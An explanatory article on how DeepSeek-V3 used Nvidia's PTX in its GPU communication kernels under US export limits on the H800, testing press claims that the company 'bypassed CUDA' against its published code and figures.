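# DeepSeek-V3's use of PTX on Nvidia GPUs and the claim that it bypassed CUDA

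## Nvidia's chips, its software and the US export rules before DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs and used PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, for part of the code that moved data between them. In January 2025, news outlets reported that the company had "bypassed CUDA", Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Doing without CUDA would make AI developers less dependent on Nvidia and weaken US export controls on its chips, but PTX is itself part of Nvidia's software.

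### How a GPU divides its work

A GPU (graphics processing unit) runs the same program, called a kernel, on many pieces of data at once. Launching a kernel can start millions of threads, each with its own item of data. *Programming Model*, a chapter of Nvidia's programming guide, describes the GPU as a collection of streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own arithmetic circuits, registers and small, fast memory, and an H800 has over a hundred SMs.

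An SM runs its threads in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. If the code branches and only half of them execute the next step, the other half sit idle until it finishes. To make code faster, programmers therefore sometimes give whole warps different jobs, so that one warp fetches data while others calculate.

Each SM has some memory of its own, but all SMs share the GPU's main memory and the L2 cache, which holds recently used data from main memory. A kernel that streams a lot of data through the L2 cache can push out data that kernels on other SMs were about to reuse. An SM that spends time copying data also has less time for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training a model.

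### From CUDA C++ to PTX to SASS

Most people who write kernels for Nvidia's chips use CUDA C++, an extension of C++. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* follows a small kernel that adds two lists of numbers through compilation. Each thread finds its position in the lists and performs a single addition. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, turns the line of C++ that does the addition into a handful of PTX instructions. Two fetch the numbers from memory, one adds them, one stores the result, and a few more work out the addresses. A second program, ptxas, then translates the PTX into SASS, the machine code for one particular kind of GPU.

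| Layer | The addition in that layer | What happens to it next |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA C++ | `c[index] = a[index] + b[index];` | nvcc compiles it to PTX |
| PTX | `add.f32 %f3, %f2, %f1;` | ptxas or the graphics driver translates it to SASS |
| SASS | `FADD R9, R2, R5` | the GPU executes it |

The SASS line comes from Nvidia's *CUDA Binary Utilities* (2026), which shows a nearly identical kernel compiled for a Blackwell chip, one generation newer than the H800. In the PTX line, `f32` means a 32-bit floating-point number, and the names that begin with a percent sign are registers, the slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on. No real processor has these registers, because PTX is the instruction set of a virtual machine, as Nvidia defines it in the PTX manual. ptxas chooses the physical registers and the final instructions, which is why Nvidia likens it to a compiler more than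 to a traditional assembler.

The extra layer exists because Nvidia changes its machine code from one generation to the next. A binary for the Ampere generation will not load on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H800, but PTX for Ampere will work because Nvidia's driver can translate it for the newer chip when the program starts. This lets an application compiled for a Turing GPU in 2018 run on a Blackwell GPU from 2025. PTX for newer chips does not work on older ones, and Nvidia's translators produce code only for Nvidia's GPUs.

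Programmers can also write PTX themselves. They seldom write a whole program in it. The usual method is to embed an instruction or two in a CUDA C++ kernel, as in this example from Nvidia's *Inline PTX Assembly in CUDA* (2026):

```
asm("add.s32 %0, %1, %2;" : "=r"(i) : "r"(j), "r"(k));
```

The text inside the first pair of quotation marks is PTX, an addition of two 32-bit integers. The rest connects it to the surrounding C++. `%0` stands for the variable `i`, which receives the result, and `%1` and `%2` stand for `j` and `k`. The statement does the same thing as `i = j + k` in ordinary C++, so there is no practical reason to write it this way. Embedded PTX is useful where C++ has no way to request a particular instruction, or where the compiler picks a slower one than an expert would. The first stage of the compiler copies the quoted text into its output without checking it, so mistakes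 are found only when ptxas processes it. The rest of the program stays the same, and it still uses the same compiler, ptxas and driver.

PTX is the lowest layer at which programmers can write code by hand with Nvidia's support. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, another chapter of the guide, states that the company does not support writing or editing GPU binaries directly.

### Two meanings of "CUDA"

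In the same chapter, Nvidia uses "CUDA" to mean a platform made up of the compilers, the libraries, the driver and the interfaces through which programs use the GPU. It calls PTX a "fundamental but sometimes invisible layer" of that platform. Programmers can also use languages other than C++, whose compilers can generate PTX and leave Nvidia's tools to translate it into machine code. The compiler for Triton, a language OpenAI developed for writing kernels, works this way.

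Programmers commonly use the word more narrowly. When one of them says that a kernel "is in CUDA", the meaning is normally that somebody wrote it in CUDA C++. On this usage a line of PTX does go beneath CUDA, much as a line of assembly language goes beneath C. On the broader usage it cannot, because it never leaves the platform. A report that a company wrote PTX "instead of CUDA" can therefore be roughly right about the language and wrong about the platform, and only the platform bears on whether the company still needs Nvidia. (In what follows, "CUDA platform" means the whole system and "CUDA C++" the language.)

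### Handwritten PTX before DeepSeek

PTX was publicly documented long before 2024. Nvidia published the first version of the manual, *PTX*, in 2007, and its *Using Inline PTX Assembly in CUDA*, part of the documentation for CUDA 8.0 (2016), showed programmers how to embed PTX instructions in their own kernels.

Nvidia's engineers also wrote PTX by hand. Since 2017 Nvidia has developed CUTLASS, an open-source collection of building blocks for fast matrix multiplication, and it says in a post on handwritten PTX that CUTLASS contains "a good deal" of it. For the post, the engineers tested a kernel that multiplies matrices and then picks the highest-scoring options, a common step in models of DeepSeek-V3's type. They ran it with PTX and with the equivalent CUDA C++. With 1,024 tokens, the PTX version reached 5,704 billion operations per second and the CUDA C++ version 4,998 billion, a gain of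 14%. With 16,384 tokens, the gain was 7%. A gain of that size is useful in code that runs billions of times, but Nvidia picked the example because it showed a benefit, and it advises most developers to leave PTX to the people who write libraries.

Nvidia published that test after DeepSeek-V3 came out, so it cannot by itself show what was normal beforehand. Better evidence is *What is Parallel Thread Execution?*, which the cloud-computing company Modal wrote in October 2024. It describes embedded PTX as uncommon but not unheard of, and as the only way to use certain features of Hopper chips. One of these was `wgmma`, an instruction with which several warps together multiply matrices. Any library using `wgmma` on an H100 or H800 at the time therefore contained PTX, whether its developers wrote it or took it from CUTLASS. Many took it from CUTLASS. In *The Present and Future of CUTLASS Tensor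 Core Programming* (2025), the Nvidia architect Vijay Thakkar's list of kernels built on CUTLASS includes DeepSeek as well as FlashAttention 2 and 3, which speed up a central step in language models.

### Why a mixture of experts keeps the network busy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a conventional, "dense" model, every token uses all of the model's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces a large part of a layer with many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 37 billion, which reduces the computation needed for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's own figures of about 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion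 for the dense LLaMA-3.1 model with 405 billion parameters.

Using experts adds traffic between GPUs, because the experts do not fit on one GPU and engineers must spread them over many. Zhao and colleagues describe an arrangement with 256 experts on 64 GPUs, four to each. Every token goes to eight of these experts and to one further expert that all tokens share. The chosen experts will mostly be on other GPUs, so the GPU that holds the token must send it to them (the "dispatch") and then gather and merge the results (the "combine"). All the other GPUs are doing the same at the same time.

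A rough calculation gives the scale. Inside the model a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers. DeepSeek uses one byte for each number on the way out and two on the way back. For nine experts, all on other GPUs, that makes

7,000 × (1 + 2) × 9 ≈ 190,000 bytes

for one token in one layer. The model has 61 layers, nearly all of them with experts, and training runs through trillions of tokens. If the links between the GPUs cannot keep up, the processors wait.

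GPUs in the same server, or node, exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a slower network that each node connects to through network cards.

Programmers rarely write the code for such exchanges. They call NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library. A training program might use NCCL to add up every GPU's version of an array and leave the total on all of them. NCCL detects which GPUs share NVLink and which it can reach only over the network, chooses a route, cuts the data into chunks and launches its own kernels to copy them. The programmer needs to know very little about the wiring, but loses some control over how the copying shares the SMs with the calculation. This tradeoff is usually a good one for a sum across all GPUs, where each GPU contributes the same amount of data. Dispatch is less regular, because the amount one GPU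 has to send to another depends on which experts its tokens need, and that changes at every step. DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for dispatch.

### The export rules and the H800

The H800 owes its design to a US regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is a rule that this agency of the US Commerce Department released on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of limiting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation and surveillance. From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip in a new category, 3A090, and the agency would presumptively refuse most applications. A chip fell into the category if it met two conditions together:

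- It could exchange data with other chips, memory excepted, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all its connections and both directions.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers is exactly at the threshold.

The H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, exceeded both limits. A chip needed a licence under 3A090 only if it exceeded both, so Nvidia could keep the processing speed and slow down the connections, as it did with the H800. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800 has the same Hopper architecture as the H100, with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second "for regulatory compliance". Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at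 all for training language models. The 600-gigabyte limit covered all of a chip's connections, so cutting NVLink to 400 left some room for the others.

The cut in NVLink bandwidth did not affect the network, because InfiniBand cards are separate devices. Each of DeepSeek's nodes had eight of these cards for its eight GPUs, and each card was rated at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second each way. The H800's NVLink figure of 400 gigabytes per second adds both directions together, so NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second each way. That is four times as fast as a network card, compared with nine times on an H100. Zhao and colleagues put the speeds in practice at about 160 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 40 for a card. DeepSeek's engineers thus had a chip that could calculate about as fast as an H100 for their purposes but had less than half its NVLink bandwidth, and they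 were running a type of model that depends heavily on communication.

Nvidia's way around the rule lasted about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, replaced the two conditions with simpler ones and dropped the bandwidth limit. A chip with the H800's processing speed now fell into the controlled category however slow its connections were, and selling one to China required a licence, which the agency would refuse by default.

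DeepSeek nevertheless trained on the H800. The company had designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but it ended up with just over two thousand, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

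## December 2024: how DeepSeek-V3 moved data between GPUs

To train DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes. Nearly every token therefore had to travel to other nodes and back in each of the 58 layers with experts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to communication at roughly 1:1. If the GPUs had alternated between the two, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

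DeepSeek dealt with this mainly through a scheduling method called DualPipe. It had divided the model's layers among 16 groups of GPUs, which pass small batches of tokens from one group to the next. Each batch goes forward through the layers to produce predictions, then backward to work out how each parameter should change. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another on the same GPU. It splits both passes into attention (the step in which tokens draw information from one another), dispatch, the experts' calculations and combine, and orders these so that the GPU calculates for one batch while the other batch's data is in transit. According to DeepSeek, nearly all of the communication overlapped with calculation in this way. The method takes extra memory because batches enter the sequence of groups at both ends, so the GPUs have to hold two copies of the model's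 parameters.

This schedule doesn't require PTX, but it runs code for moving data and code for calculating on the same chip at the same time, so the two compete for SMs and space in the L2 cache.

### A token's route to its experts and back

Before a token can go anywhere, the model has to pick its experts. It scores all 256 of the experts it can choose from, leaving aside the one that every token uses. The score for expert *i* is

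*s*ᵢ = sigmoid(*u* · *e*ᵢ)

where *u* is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token and *e*ᵢ is a list of the same length that the model has learned for that expert. The product is large when the two lists are similar, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. After each training step, DeepSeek also adjusts a small correction to the scores, down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones, so that no GPU ends up with far more tokens than the rest.

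An ordinary mixture of experts would now take the eight highest scores. DeepSeek added node-limited routing, which sends each token to at most four nodes. For each node, which holds 32 experts, the model adds up the two highest scores. It keeps the four nodes with the highest totals and takes the token's eight experts from those nodes. A token can lose one of its best experts this way if the other experts on that node score low. DeepSeek thus changed the model itself to suit the network. Zhao and colleagues report checking how this routing affected accuracy, starting with small models, but they give no figure.

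The restriction reduces the time spent sending tokens between nodes because each node needs only one copy of a token, however many experts on that node the token uses. For example, if a token on GPU 3 of one node uses experts on GPUs 1 and 6 of another, GPU 3 sends a single copy over InfiniBand to GPU 3 of the other node, which forwards it to GPUs 1 and 6 over NVLink. If sending a token to one node takes time *t*, reaching eight experts on eight different nodes would take 8*t*. With at most four nodes, it takes at most 4*t*.

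The copy always goes to the GPU with the same number because of how DeepSeek wired the cluster. Each GPU has its own network card, and Zhao and colleagues describe eight separate networks, or "planes", one for each GPU position in a node. A message sent directly from GPU 3 to GPU 6 in another node would have to change planes, which means passing through another card and crossing a node's internal connections. Forwarding over NVLink already makes that crossing. The GPU that receives a token tries to forward it without waiting for the tokens behind it, so the network and NVLink carry data at the same time.

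Combine runs the route in reverse, with some addition on the way. The output of the layer for a token is a sum,

*h* = *u* + *E*ₛ(*u*) + Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*u*)

in which *E*ₛ is the shared expert, the *E*ᵢ are the eight selected experts and the weights *g*ᵢ, which add up to 1, come from their scores. A sum can be done in parts. In the example, GPUs 1 and 6 return their results over NVLink to GPU 3 of their node. GPU 3 adds them together and sends one list of numbers back over InfiniBand, and the token's home GPU adds up the contributions of the different nodes. The results travel as two-byte numbers, because DeepSeek judged one byte too imprecise for this step, so combine carries twice as much data as dispatch. In the backward pass the two trade places: undoing a dispatch takes a combine, and undoing a combine takes a dispatch.

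### Twenty SMs that do no matrix multiplication

On an H800, the forwarding and adding have to run on the same SMs that do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek set aside 20 of them for this work, about 15% of the 132 it lists for the H800 in its recommendations to chipmakers.

It divided the 20 SMs into ten channels, which comes to two SMs for each. Within a channel, different warps do different jobs:

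| Dispatch | Combine |
|---|---|
| Send tokens over InfiniBand | Send results over NVLink |
| Forward arriving tokens from InfiniBand to NVLink | Add up results arriving over NVLink and forward the sum to InfiniBand |
| Receive tokens over NVLink | Receive sums over InfiniBand and add them up |

Giving each warp a single job keeps its threads from idling, and a warp waiting for the network does not hold up one with data to forward. The amount of work in each job depends on where the tokens are going, so the kernels adjust the number of warps on each job to match.

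DeepSeek called SMs an expensive resource to use for communication, since their matrix-multiplication circuits sit unused during that work, and asked chipmakers for a separate processor to take it over. Its online service already avoided the forwarding in the stage that generates text token by token. In that stage, the network cards deliver each token directly to the GPU that needs it, which leaves the SMs free to calculate, according to Zhao and colleagues.

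### Which link set the pace

In February 2025, two months after the model came out, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEP*, published DeepSeek's dispatch and combine kernels as an open-source library, with a warning that the code may differ slightly from what the technical report describes. They tested it with the settings from DeepSeek-V3's training: 4,096 tokens at a time, each with 7,168 values of one byte for dispatch. One copy of such a batch from one GPU is

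4,096 × 7,168 bytes ≈ 29.4 megabytes.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives speeds of 50 gigabytes per second for InfiniBand and 160 for NVLink, which leads to these times for one dispatch:

| Transfer | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, one copy to each of 4 nodes | 117 MB | 2.35 ms |
| InfiniBand, one copy to each of 8 nodes | 235 MB | 4.70 ms |
| NVLink, one copy to each of 8 experts | 235 MB | 1.47 ms |

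Node-limited routing halves the time on the network, from 4.70 to 2.35 milliseconds. NVLink transfers take only 1.47 milliseconds and run at the same time, so they are not the bottleneck, but they would become one if each token used enough experts. In the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy of a token to a node, NVLink can pass on 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 copies, or 12.8 across four nodes. DeepSeek rounds this to 13 and notes that it could have raised the number of experts per token from eight to 13 without increasing communication time.

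This simplified calculation counts all four nodes as remote, although one is often the token's own, and assumes that no token arrives directly at the GPU that holds its expert. It leaves out the shared expert and the scaling factors that go with one-byte numbers, one for every 128 values. It also uses the network card's rated speed, but Zhao and colleagues assume a lower 40 gigabytes per second in practice, which would widen NVLink's lead.

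The H800's reduced NVLink therefore did not slow this step down. An H100's NVLink, at a nominal 450 gigabytes per second each way, would have cut the NVLink time to about 0.5 milliseconds, but the tokens would still have spent 2.35 milliseconds on InfiniBand, which the export rules had not restricted. If each node had waited for a complete batch before forwarding it, the two times would have added up to 3.8 milliseconds on an H800 and 2.9 on an H100. DeepSeek's kernels made up for the slower NVLink by using both links at once, which they could do because the model used no more than 13 experts per token.

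The cut in NVLink bandwidth did limit DeepSeek in another way. Many developers of large models use tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs each hold a slice of the same matrix, multiply by that slice and then add up their partial results. The GPUs have to combine results several times per layer, usually over NVLink. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth. Without it, each GPU has to hold whole matrices, along with the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. DeepSeek made room without using PTX, by storing some of those results as one-byte numbers, recomputing others when needed, and keeping a running average of the parameters in CPU memory.

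How close the kernels came to the limits of the hardware is clear from DeepSeek's own tests of the library. The figures below include an improvement of up to 30% that engineers at Tencent contributed in April 2025:

| GPUs | Link | Dispatch | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one node) | NVLink | 153 GB/s | 158 GB/s |
| 16 | InfiniBand | 43 GB/s | 43 GB/s |
| 32 | InfiniBand | 58 GB/s | 57 GB/s |
| 64 | InfiniBand | 51 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

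Inside a node, the kernels use almost all of the 160 gigabytes per second (GB/s) that NVLink can deliver. Three of the InfiniBand results exceed the 50 GB/s that a network card can carry, presumably because they include copies for a token's own node, which never cross the network. With 64 GPUs, about one copy in eight would stay inside its node, and the true load on the card would be around 45 GB/s. Tencent's changes improved performance by "up to 30%", so the February release must have already reached at least about 39 GB/s in dispatch with 64 GPUs, which is most of what the network offered.

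### What DeepSeek credited to PTX

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" mentions PTX in only one sentence of its description of these kernels. It says that the engineers used "customized PTX instructions" and automatically tuned the size of the chunks in which the data moves, and that this significantly reduced L2 cache use and interference with other SMs.

The claimed benefit therefore goes to the other 112 SMs, which do the model's arithmetic. Tokens passing through the shared L2 cache can push out parts of the matrices that those SMs are about to reuse. DualPipe runs communication and arithmetic at the same time through most of the training, so even a small disturbance would recur constantly.

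DeepSeek gives no measurements to support the claim, such as training speed with and without the PTX or how often the calculating SMs missed the cache. It also doesn't name the instructions or separate their effect from that of the chunk size. The bandwidth tests can't verify the claim because they measure how fast the data moves, not how much the movement slows down other kernels. Nvidia's gains of 7% and 14% from handwritten PTX are of limited relevance because they came from a kernel that multiplies matrices.

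Readers can calculate the effects of other design decisions from the published numbers. Limiting each token to at most four nodes halves the worst-case network traffic, and sending one-byte numbers halves it again for dispatch. DeepSeek attributes the low number of reserved SMs to the communication strategy as a whole.

### A load instruction used against the rules

The library does identify one unusual piece of PTX. It is an instruction for reading from memory, and its full name is `ld.global.nc.L1::no_allocate.L2::256B`. Each part of the name specifies something about the read:

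| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ld.global` | Load a value from the GPU's main memory |
| `.nc` | Go through a "non-coherent" cache, which does not keep track of changes to the data |
| `.L1::no_allocate` | Do not keep a copy in the L1 cache, the small cache inside each SM |
| `.L2::256B` | Fetch 256 bytes into the L2 cache, in the expectation that the neighbouring data will be needed next |

*DeepSeek's customised CUDA PTX instruction*, a blog post about the library's code, says the third part is meant to keep data that the SM will use only once from pushing other data out of its cache. The fourth part cannot affect the result, since Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, an edition of the PTX manual, describes the same modifier on a related copying instruction as only a performance hint.

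The problem with `.nc` is that a non-coherent cache may keep supplying an old value after another GPU or SM has written a new one to the same address. Nvidia's specification therefore requires that data read this way stay unchanged while the kernel runs. Even people who write compilers for PTX found that wording hard to interpret. Savonichev (2021), in *[PATCH] D112466*, discussed it with another developer of LLVM, an open-source compiler project. The other developer took it to describe an ordinary load that bypasses a cache, but Savonichev was not sure.

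DeepSeek's use breaks the rule on any strict reading. The dispatch kernel reads from buffers that other GPUs are filling while it runs. The buffers work as queues, reusing the same addresses for successive groups of tokens. If a cache still held an address's contents from the previous round, the kernel would read an old token instead of the new one, and training would continue on wrong data without any error message. *DeepEP* itself calls the usage "undefined-behavior", the usual term for code whose result the specification does not guarantee.

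The engineers came to it by trial and error. The safe choice is a volatile load, which reads the value again every time in case something else has changed it. These loads were slow, partly because Nvidia's compiler did not unroll loops of volatile loads written in PTX. Unrolling rearranges a loop so that a thread requests several values before it stores the first, which makes copying faster because the waiting times overlap. DeepSeek tried `__ldg`, a CUDA C++ function that produces a non-coherent load. It was significantly faster than volatile loads, even those the engineers had unrolled by hand, but the results were sometimes wrong.

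DeepSeek's engineers then read in Nvidia's documentation that on Hopper chips the non-coherent cache and the L1 cache are the same hardware, so they added `.L1::no_allocate` to the load. Tests on Hopper gave correct results. DeepSeek's guess is that this works because the load no longer leaves a copy in the L1 cache, so a later load can't read an old value from it. That explanation requires the chip to apply `.L1::no_allocate` every time, though a chip could treat it as a hint and ignore it. Nvidia has not promised that it will always be applied, and another generation of chips could behave differently. DeepSeek says the performance is "much better" but gives no number.

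It is also uncertain whether this instruction was among those DeepSeek meant in December 2024. DeepSeek described a reduction in L2 cache use, but `.L1::no_allocate` concerns the L1 cache, and `.L2::256B` brings more data into L2 at a time. The chunk size or some other instruction may have contributed more to that reduction.

Developers whose kernels fail on other hardware can turn the instruction off by setting `DISABLE_AGGRESSIVE_PTX_INSTRS=1` when they build the library. DeepSeek also listed the complete removal of undefined-behaviour PTX as planned work.

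## January 2025: the claim that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA, tested against its code

DeepSeek's technical report had been out for a month before its sentence about "customized PTX instructions" made headlines. By then DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply. Journalists wanted to know how a Chinese company had trained V3 on 2,048 restricted GPUs, and PTX seemed to explain it.

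### From a broker's newsletter to a headline

The claim goes back to Han and Kim (2025), in *AI Weekly*, a newsletter from the South Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities dated 3 January. The X user @Jukanlosreve cited its analysis of DeepSeek, and Anton Shilov of the technology site Tom's Hardware cited that user in late January. None of them could check the analysis against the code, because DeepSeek did not publish its communication kernels until February. In the same issue, Han and Kim wrote that Nvidia was strengthening its hold on the market through CUDA, so they were not predicting trouble for the company.

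Shilov's article first ran under the headline *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA, uses assembly-like PTX programming instead*, which survives in the site's forum. The site later changed the first half to *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough bypasses industry-standard CUDA for some functions* and called PTX "Nvidia's" in the second. These changes limited the claim to part of DeepSeek's code and showed that PTX, like CUDA, comes from Nvidia.

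In the article, Shilov correctly placed PTX between CUDA C++ and machine code, but he was less reliable on what DeepSeek had done with it. He suggested that the 20 SMs set aside for communication were "possibly for compressing and decompressing data", whereas DeepSeek had described them as forwarding tokens and adding up results. He also credited DeepSeek with ten times the efficiency of companies like Meta, and in the next sentence named PTX as one of the causes. Some readers attributed the tenfold gain to PTX. One wrote on the site's forum that he was surprised a switch from compiled code to assembly could give a factor of ten, since three to five was typical in his experience. Another replied that PTX alone had not produced the gain.

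Ben Thompson had gone further on 27 January in *DeepSeek FAQ*, published in his newsletter Stratechery. He wrote that programming 20 of an H800's 132 SMs to manage communication was "actually impossible to do in CUDA", and that optimising to this degree made sense only for a company confined to H800s. But he still listed CUDA as one of Nvidia's two main advantages, along with the company's ability to connect many chips into one large virtual GPU.

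### Patel's and Lambert's account

In early February Lex Fridman interviewed Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert said that DeepSeek had made changes "at or below the CUDA layer", according to the podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. He added that few people can do this well, and that they work at DeepSeek and the leading American labs.

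When Fridman remarked that DeepSeek "went below CUDA", Patel replied that PTX resembles assembly language but is "still part of technically CUDA". He said DeepSeek had not used NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, and had instead scheduled its own communication on particular SMs. Patel said Meta had written a custom version of NCCL for Llama 3, and that OpenAI and Anthropic employ people who do similar work. Most companies don't bother because the gains are not worth the time. He thought DeepSeek might have done it better than the others, since the limits on its chips gave it more reason to, but the American labs had published too little for anyone to compare.

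Patel got one detail wrong. He described the SMs as switching between "allreduce" and "allgather", two standard operations in which every GPU contributes equally. DeepSeek's report instead describes dispatch and combine, which are less regular. *NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, reports that NCCL's general all-to-all exchange treats every GPU alike and handles such uneven traffic inefficiently. DeepSeek was therefore filling a gap in Nvidia's library more than replacing something that already worked well.

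Patel also warned that code of this kind fits one model design at one size, and that a small change to the design can break it, whereas NCCL works for any model. The published library only partly supports this warning. Developers can choose the number of experts and the size of each token's data when they call the library, but DeepSeek tuned the default settings for its own cluster, and *DeepEP* recommends that other users run all the tests to find the best settings for theirs.

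### Whether DeepSeek did without CUDA

Anyone who wants to run the first version of DeepEP needs the following:

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| An Ampere or Hopper GPU, or another that supports Hopper's PTX | Runs the kernels |
| CUDA 11.0 or later for Ampere, 12.3 or later for Hopper | Compiles the kernels and runs them |
| NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library | Lets a GPU write directly into the memory of GPUs in other nodes |
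| NVLink | Connects the GPUs inside a node |
| A network that can write to a remote computer's memory directly, such as InfiniBand | Connects the nodes |
| PyTorch 2.1 or later and Python 3.8 or later | Let a training program call the library |

Only the last row and some of the possible networks come from outside Nvidia. Without NVSHMEM, the library loses all communication between nodes, which DeepSeek wrote the PTX to support. DeepSeek released most of the code under the permissive MIT licence but had to leave the parts that refer to NVSHMEM under Nvidia's own licence.

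DeepSeek warned that the library might differ slightly from the code that trained V3. Even if it does, DeepSeek did not do without the CUDA platform, because PTX is part of it. DeepSeek's use of PTX was also consistent with Nvidia's stated goals for it. The Korean blog post smallake's *DeepSeek는 어떻게 저성능 Nvidia를 고성능으로 바꾸었을까*, which traced the Tom's Hardware story back to Mirae, quotes those goals from Nvidia's PTX manual. They include making it easier to write libraries and fast kernels by hand.

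### Whether CUDA C++ could have done the job

Thompson's claim concerned the division of the chip into SMs that calculate and SMs that communicate. In DeepEP, a developer makes that division with one line of Python:

```
Buffer.set_num_sms(24)
```

CUDA C++ has always allowed this kind of control. In the ordinary C++ code that launches a kernel, the programmer sets the number of blocks, which are groups of threads that each run on a single SM. A kernel with 24 blocks can therefore occupy at most 24 SMs, which leaves the others free for kernels that do the model's arithmetic.

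Sending tokens to experts doesn't require PTX either. Goldman and colleagues describe a common method, available in training frameworks such as Megatron-Core and Tutel, in which the CPU directs the work. The program sorts the tokens by destination, calls NCCL's all-to-all exchange, and puts the tokens back in order once the experts have finished. DeepSeek combined these steps in GPU kernels that instruct the network card directly, which avoids the delay of returning to the CPU between steps. This design is better because it moves decisions from the CPU to the GPU, not because of the language used for individual instructions.

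A narrower version of Thompson's claim is true. DeepEP uses an unusual load instruction with exact cache settings, which programmers have to write in PTX. The kernels still divide up the SMs and deliver the tokens when that instruction is switched off, but more slowly.

Later evidence goes against Thompson's other point, that such work made sense only on H800s. Nvidia's engineers adapted some of DeepEP's kernels and tested them on H100s, whose NVLink was not slowed to meet export rules. DeepSeek has since published results for DeepEP on the newer Blackwell chips. A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data over the network whatever the speed of NVLink, so owners of unrestricted chips also benefit from sending it efficiently.

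### Where the tenfold saving came from

Shilov's comparison with Meta roughly matches the published figures. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours for the full training of V3, as Thompson noted, and Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter version. The figures for operations per token come from Zhao and colleagues.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
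|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token in training | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8 |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion | 1.0 |
| GPU hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |

Nearly all of the gap in GPU hours comes from the first row, and so from the mixture of experts. PTX can help a chip run a model's operations faster but cannot reduce how many the model requires.

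Dividing the ratio of hours by the other two ratios leaves a factor of about 1.1 for everything else. This factor does not measure the effect of PTX, because it combines effects that offset each other. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on one-byte numbers, which a Hopper chip can process about twice as fast as two-byte ones, but V3 also had to move far more data between nodes than a dense model does. DeepSeek kept that traffic from delaying the calculations mainly by using the DualPipe schedule, not PTX.

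Nvidia's own tests, which found gains of 7% and 14%, give a rough idea of how much handwritten PTX can improve a kernel's performance. If PTX had made all of V3's training 14% faster, which is a generous assumption, it would have raised an 8.8-fold advantage to a tenfold one.

The GPUs were also far from their limits. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens require

250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

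Thompson put the theoretical capacity of the 2,048 GPUs at 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with one-byte numbers. At that speed, the main stage of training would have taken 11 days, but it took 54. Some of the arithmetic used numbers stored in more than one byte, which lowers the realistic maximum, and large training runs never reach their theoretical speed. Still, V3 was cheap to train because it needed little computation, and DeepSeek did not have to run its chips at extraordinary speed.

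Patel gave most of the credit to the mixture of experts and to multi-head latent attention. The latter compresses the data a model stores about earlier tokens in a text to avoid recomputing it for each new token. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), it reduces this data by about 93%. That saves memory mainly when people use the finished model, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices better than its low training cost.

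Llama 3.1 is also a favourable comparison for V3. On the podcast, Lambert guessed that a mixture-of-experts model might need about 30% less computation than a dense model of equal quality, with wide variation between implementations. If he is anywhere near right, the design alone cannot explain how V3 rivalled Llama 3.1 with a tenth of the computation. The rest would have to come from better data, other improvements to the model and its training, or inefficiency on Meta's side.

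### Whether PTX loosened the tie to Nvidia

Some reporters saw DeepSeek's use of PTX as a step away from Nvidia. In *DeepSeek Could Use Domestic Chinese Chips After Learning From NVIDIA's GPUs*, Zafar relayed a suggestion that the company could use its PTX expertise to get more performance out of Chinese chips.

For the code, the opposite is true. Ordinary CUDA C++ resembles the languages that other chipmakers offer, and AMD provides tools for converting it, but programmers have to replace a line of PTX by hand with code that suits the other chip. DeepEP's unusual load instruction is even more restrictive, because DeepSeek vouched for it on only one generation of Nvidia chips.

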